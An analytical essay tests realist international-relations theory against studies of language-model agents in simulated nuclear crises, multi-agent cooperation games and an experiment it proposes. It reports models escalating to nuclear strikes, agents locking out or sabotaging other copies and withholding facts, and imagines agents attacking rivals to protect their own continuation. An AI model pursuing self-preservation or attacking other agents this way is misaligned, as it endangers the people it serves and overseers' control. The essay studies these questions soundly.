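Realists write about what "France wants" or "China fears", treating each state as a single rational actor. Critics call this a fiction because ministers, generals and voters want different things. An elected leader may also think no further ahead than the next election, and other people suffer most of the harm from a war. The assumption is most accurate when a country faces invasion and nearly everyone in it wants the same thing. At other times, a state's foreign policy may serve the groups that shaped it without making the state safer.

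Whereas a state contains many people who have to settle on one policy, an AI model is a single set of weights that can adopt a different goal in every conversation. It may bargain hard for a seller in one conversation and for a buyer in the next. It may pursue its goal very consistently within one task, but nobody could infer from this whether the model has any goal across all its tasks, or what that goal would be.

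Agents' choices also change with details that should not matter to a rational actor. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that language-model agents tended to cooperate in two kinds of game, but the results depended on the prompt, the context and the exact model. Other studies it cites found behaviour so inconsistent that it looked more random than strategic. Tarsney, whose proofs assume that agents maximise expected utility, is sceptical of the argument that any sufficiently optimised agent must do so.

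A team of agents can be less rational than its members, much as a government can. Anthropic divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents. The facts all four knew pointed to the wrong answer, and only one agent knew the decisive facts. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. The agents tended either to withhold their private facts or to give way to the majority.

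Agents that think alike can also do badly because they all make the same choice. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same moment, which reduced their rewards. In another experiment, agents that shared a computer system with limited capacity tried to get their jobs accepted by asking repeatedly. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

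Realists expect conflict between actors that reason well about a dangerous situation. But when Anthropic's three copies fought, the older models escalated because they failed to consider what the others were trying to do. A model that understood the others' aims could often arrange a truce. Yet even the most capable models often locked the others out first and made peace later. If agents could delete each other, that first move might destroy the others before they could make peace.

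The rationality premise is therefore doubtful for today's agents, as it is for states, but it may become more accurate as models improve. Realism would then be a better guide to their behaviour, though conflict would not necessarily be more likely. A more rational agent would be better at spotting real threats and less likely to mistake a colleague's work for an attack.

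## What experiments with language models playing states can show

Several researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary governments and watched them handle a crisis. Each model plays a state and has that state's interests to defend. The results can still look like evidence about anarchy among AI agents, because the players are AI agents, no authority protects them, and they often escalate.

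### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. The two states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has better technology and more nuclear warheads, while State Beta has a far larger army and a leader given to dramatic gestures. The crises include a dispute that allies are watching, a race for rare minerals and a suspected plan for a surprise nuclear attack.

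On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced a move and chose one, which could differ from the move it had announced. The models had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Any move at the nuclear level carried a 5–15% risk of going further than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

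In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets. In 16, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, the kind that destroys cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two happened when accidents pushed GPT-5.2's already extreme moves to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

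Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about, though half of these games ended in a knockout well before the deadline. Leaving out the games against copies, the wins and losses were:

| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

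Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate further. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. On the last turn of the race for minerals, when it was behind, it wrote that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", launched a tactical strike and won. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's training rewarded harmless-sounding answers, which made it reluctant to escalate but did not rule escalation out. Payne adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

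The 0% comes from four games and the 75% from eight. If deadlines made no difference, chance would still split six wins in twelve games at least this unevenly about 6% of the time. As Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation", whereas the stories without deadlines were about reputation and rank. GPT-5.2 may have responded to the danger as much as to the deadlines.

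### The model, the role and the rules

Payne treats GPT-5.2's losses as support for realism, writing that Mearsheimer's theory predicts "states (or models) pursuing restraint will be systematically exploited". The words "or models" extend a theory about states to language models. Whether the games justify this extension depends on what caused the losses.

The rules of Payne's game explain much of the results. On each turn, the side that chose the more forceful move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game. A simple computer program that always ordered a tactical nuclear strike would therefore always beat one that always ordered border raids, although neither program would fear or want anything. Nuclear war used up a side's armed forces, but the score was based on territory, not casualties, and two sides that kept the peace gained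 nothing. Mearsheimer argues that anarchy leads states to care about relative gains. Payne's rules make relative gains the sole object of the game, so the results cannot confirm that part of the theory.

The role also matters. The briefing described State Beta's leader as "intuitive with bravado" and as a mixture of pragmatism and "ideological fervor". When Gemini played this leader, it wrote about its own "intuitive with bravado" style and its "public ideological fervor". These phrases come from the description of the character, though Payne presents such remarks as a model reflecting on itself. The briefing did not determine everything the models wrote. Gemini and GPT-5.2 both played both leaders, but Gemini described unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of its turns and GPT-5.2 never did. Payne found that each model behaved in much the same way whichever leader it played. But every role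 was a national leader in a confrontation, so the games cannot show how the models would behave in other roles.

How far a crisis escalated depended heavily on which models were playing. In the scenario where allies were watching the dispute, a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Payne counts this as evidence against structural realism, which predicts that actors in similar positions will behave similarly.

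GPT-5.2's own tendencies, perhaps from its training, can therefore explain why it held back, and the game's rules can explain why it lost as a result. Neither explanation requires AI agents to fear one another. The fictional leaders could face prison or execution if they lost, but nothing in the game threatened to delete the losing model.

The study therefore bears on rivalry between states, particularly on what might happen if governments relied on these models in a crisis. Payne describes a similar purpose in a companion article, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), which predicts that models will support human strategists and, before long, help with lower-level combat decisions. Because the game rewards the more forceful side, it cannot show that the AI itself has a taste for nuclear weapons, as the headline of Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026)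 suggests it does.

### From escalation in every model to a more mixed picture

In an earlier experiment, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) did tell the agents that they were dealing with other AIs. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* describes their simulations of eight nations over 14 days, which tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated later. The nations built up their armed forces even when the simulation began without a conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

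A single model ran all eight nations in each simulation, so the arms races were between copies of the same model. But each copy was given a nation's history and goals, and some of those goals conflicted. One nation, for example, wanted to recover lost territory by any available means. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they did not sufficiently study agents without conflicting goals. Their result was an important early warning about using such models in government, but it does not show that copies of a model would become enemies if they were not given opposing countries to run.

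Later work found that how much the models escalate depends heavily on the set-up. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with one small model. When they asked it to think privately about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57% and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Reducing the randomness of its answers lowered the score by up to 48%. They tested only one model, but if fewer than 50 extra words can change the score this much, the original score is weak evidence of a fixed disposition.

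In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested models in a role closer to how a government might use them. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend a course of action to a named country in 151 scenarios, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. When asked the same question about escalation five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

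These rates look far lower than Payne's, but they are shares of answers to separate questions, while Payne's are shares of whole games. The two sides in Payne's games made about 31 decisions between them on average. Even if each decision carried only a 2% chance of nuclear use, it would occur in nearly half of games that long. The remaining difference could come from the models, the stories or Payne's scoring, since Jensen and colleagues kept no score.

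### Four things such a study might measure

When a language model playing a president orders an attack, the order could be evidence about any of four things:

- **How the model advises a state.** Jensen and colleagues measured this in a simple form, with multiple-choice questions. They did not study whether officials would follow the advice.
- **How well it imitates statesmen in its training data.** This requires a comparison with people, and Payne's games had no human players. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) separates models that act for themselves from models that stand in for people. Stand-ins can be poor even in simple games. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared models with published data on people who could pay into a shared pot. People paid in less as the game went on, while the models' payments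 stayed level or rose.
- **How it pursues a goal that somebody assigned to it.** Payne and Rivera and colleagues both measured this, with the security and ambitions of a fictional state as the goal.
- **How it treats other AIs when its own continuation is at stake.** None of these studies measured this. Anthropic's experiment in which copies sabotaged each other's work comes closer, but those copies were defending their assignments.

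Only the last of these would be direct evidence about anarchy among AI agents. A model could advise Pakistan badly or play Khrushchev well without having any preference about whether another AI destroyed the model itself.

### Conflict is one failure among three

Agents could also cause trouble in ways that have little to do with fear. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate although they have the same goal, as when two rescue drones search one valley and leave the next unsearched. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by fixing prices.

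Realism predicts conflict, but it does not explain the drones, which do not threaten each other and need a better plan rather than a protector. It also explains collusion poorly, because realists expect anarchy to make cooperation difficult, while collusion is dangerous because agents may find cooperation too easy. An authority that enforced every agreement between agents would reduce conflict, but it would also help sellers keep a promise to raise prices.

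Payne's game could hardly produce anything but conflict. The two players had opposite goals, which rules out miscoordination in this sense, and they had nothing to gain by colluding. How often conflict occurred in the game is therefore no guide to which of the three failures would be most common among real agents.

### When the other player is an AI

A few experiments test how models treat one another without having them play states. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) uses a game in which two models each receive 10 points per round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally. If both models contribute everything, each gets 16 points, and if neither contributes, each keeps 10. But a model gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes, so it always earns more in that round by keeping its points.

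Long and Teplica had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 play each other, and told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that they were playing themselves. When both were instructed to maximise their own points, each contributed about 3 points more per round if told it was playing itself. That would make sense if each predicted that a copy would make the same choice, since 16 points is better than 10. But when both were instructed to put collective welfare first, they contributed less if told they were playing themselves, which this reasoning does not explain.

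The effects were also fragile. After the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped reminding the models who the opponent was, the extra 3 points shrank to half a point or less. In another test, four real copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with the cooperative instructions contributed more when told they were playing copies, the reverse of the earlier result. Long and Teplica do not know why the label matters. Their results do not support the idea that models are naturally loyal or hostile to their copies.

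*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared how 16 models played against themselves and against other models. Most cooperated with others about as much as with themselves, or less. A model can cooperate less with others without recognising when it is playing a copy of itself, because a model that returns cooperation will do well against itself and cooperate less with a model that cheats.

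These games concern AIs dealing with AIs, which Payne's games do only on the surface. But the models played for points, and a low score did not endanger them.

### An experiment that would separate the two contests

In Payne's games, the model played the leader, so the state's goals and the agent's could not differ. A better experiment would use a delegation game, in which each agent acts for a principal whose preferences are separate from the agent's.

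Suppose two people play a game for real money, and each has an AI agent on its own server. Each agent works for its principal but also has a long project of its own, which ends if its server shuts down for good. In every round, each agent divides its computing time among its principal's work, its own project, defence, and attacks that could permanently shut down the other agent, and nobody protects either agent.

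The researchers would then vary two things independently. The principals would earn money either at each other's expense or together, and the agents' projects would either conflict or be compatible. This table shows how often agents might attack under three explanations, with invented numbers:

| Principals | Agents' projects | Agents adopt their principals' rivalry | Agents fight over their own projects | Agents fear each other |
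| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rivals | Conflict | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Rivals | Compatible | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Allies | Conflict | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Allies | Compatible | 5% | 5% | 40% |

All three explanations predict the same result in the top row, so an experiment with only rival principals and rival agents could not distinguish between them. The bottom row is the most useful test of realism, because safety is the only thing anyone there has to fight about.

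As a further check, the researchers could protect just one of the agents by promising to restore it from a backup after any attack, and showing that they keep the promise. If that agent had been attacking out of fear, it would then have little reason to continue, but it could still attack its unprotected rival for its principal's sake or to stop a conflicting project.

The researchers should also run the same game with the same payoffs but describe the players as countries, then as companies, then as programs on servers. If attacks were common only among "countries", the models would probably be imitating text about states from their training data. It would also help to check what kind of player each agent assumes it is facing. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) does this for coordination games by classifying whether a model's answer treats the other player as a person, an AI or a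 copy of itself.

If the instructions tell an agent to protect its project, the experiment again measures how well it pursues an assigned goal. In some games, the researchers could leave survival out of the instructions, give no reward for it, and see whether agents still use computing time for defence. Even then, an agent might be playing the part of a threatened AI from a novel, much as Gemini played State Beta's leader. It might also not regard losing one server as its end if its weights were safe elsewhere. In that case, a low rate of attacks would show only that the researchers had threatened something the agent did not care about.
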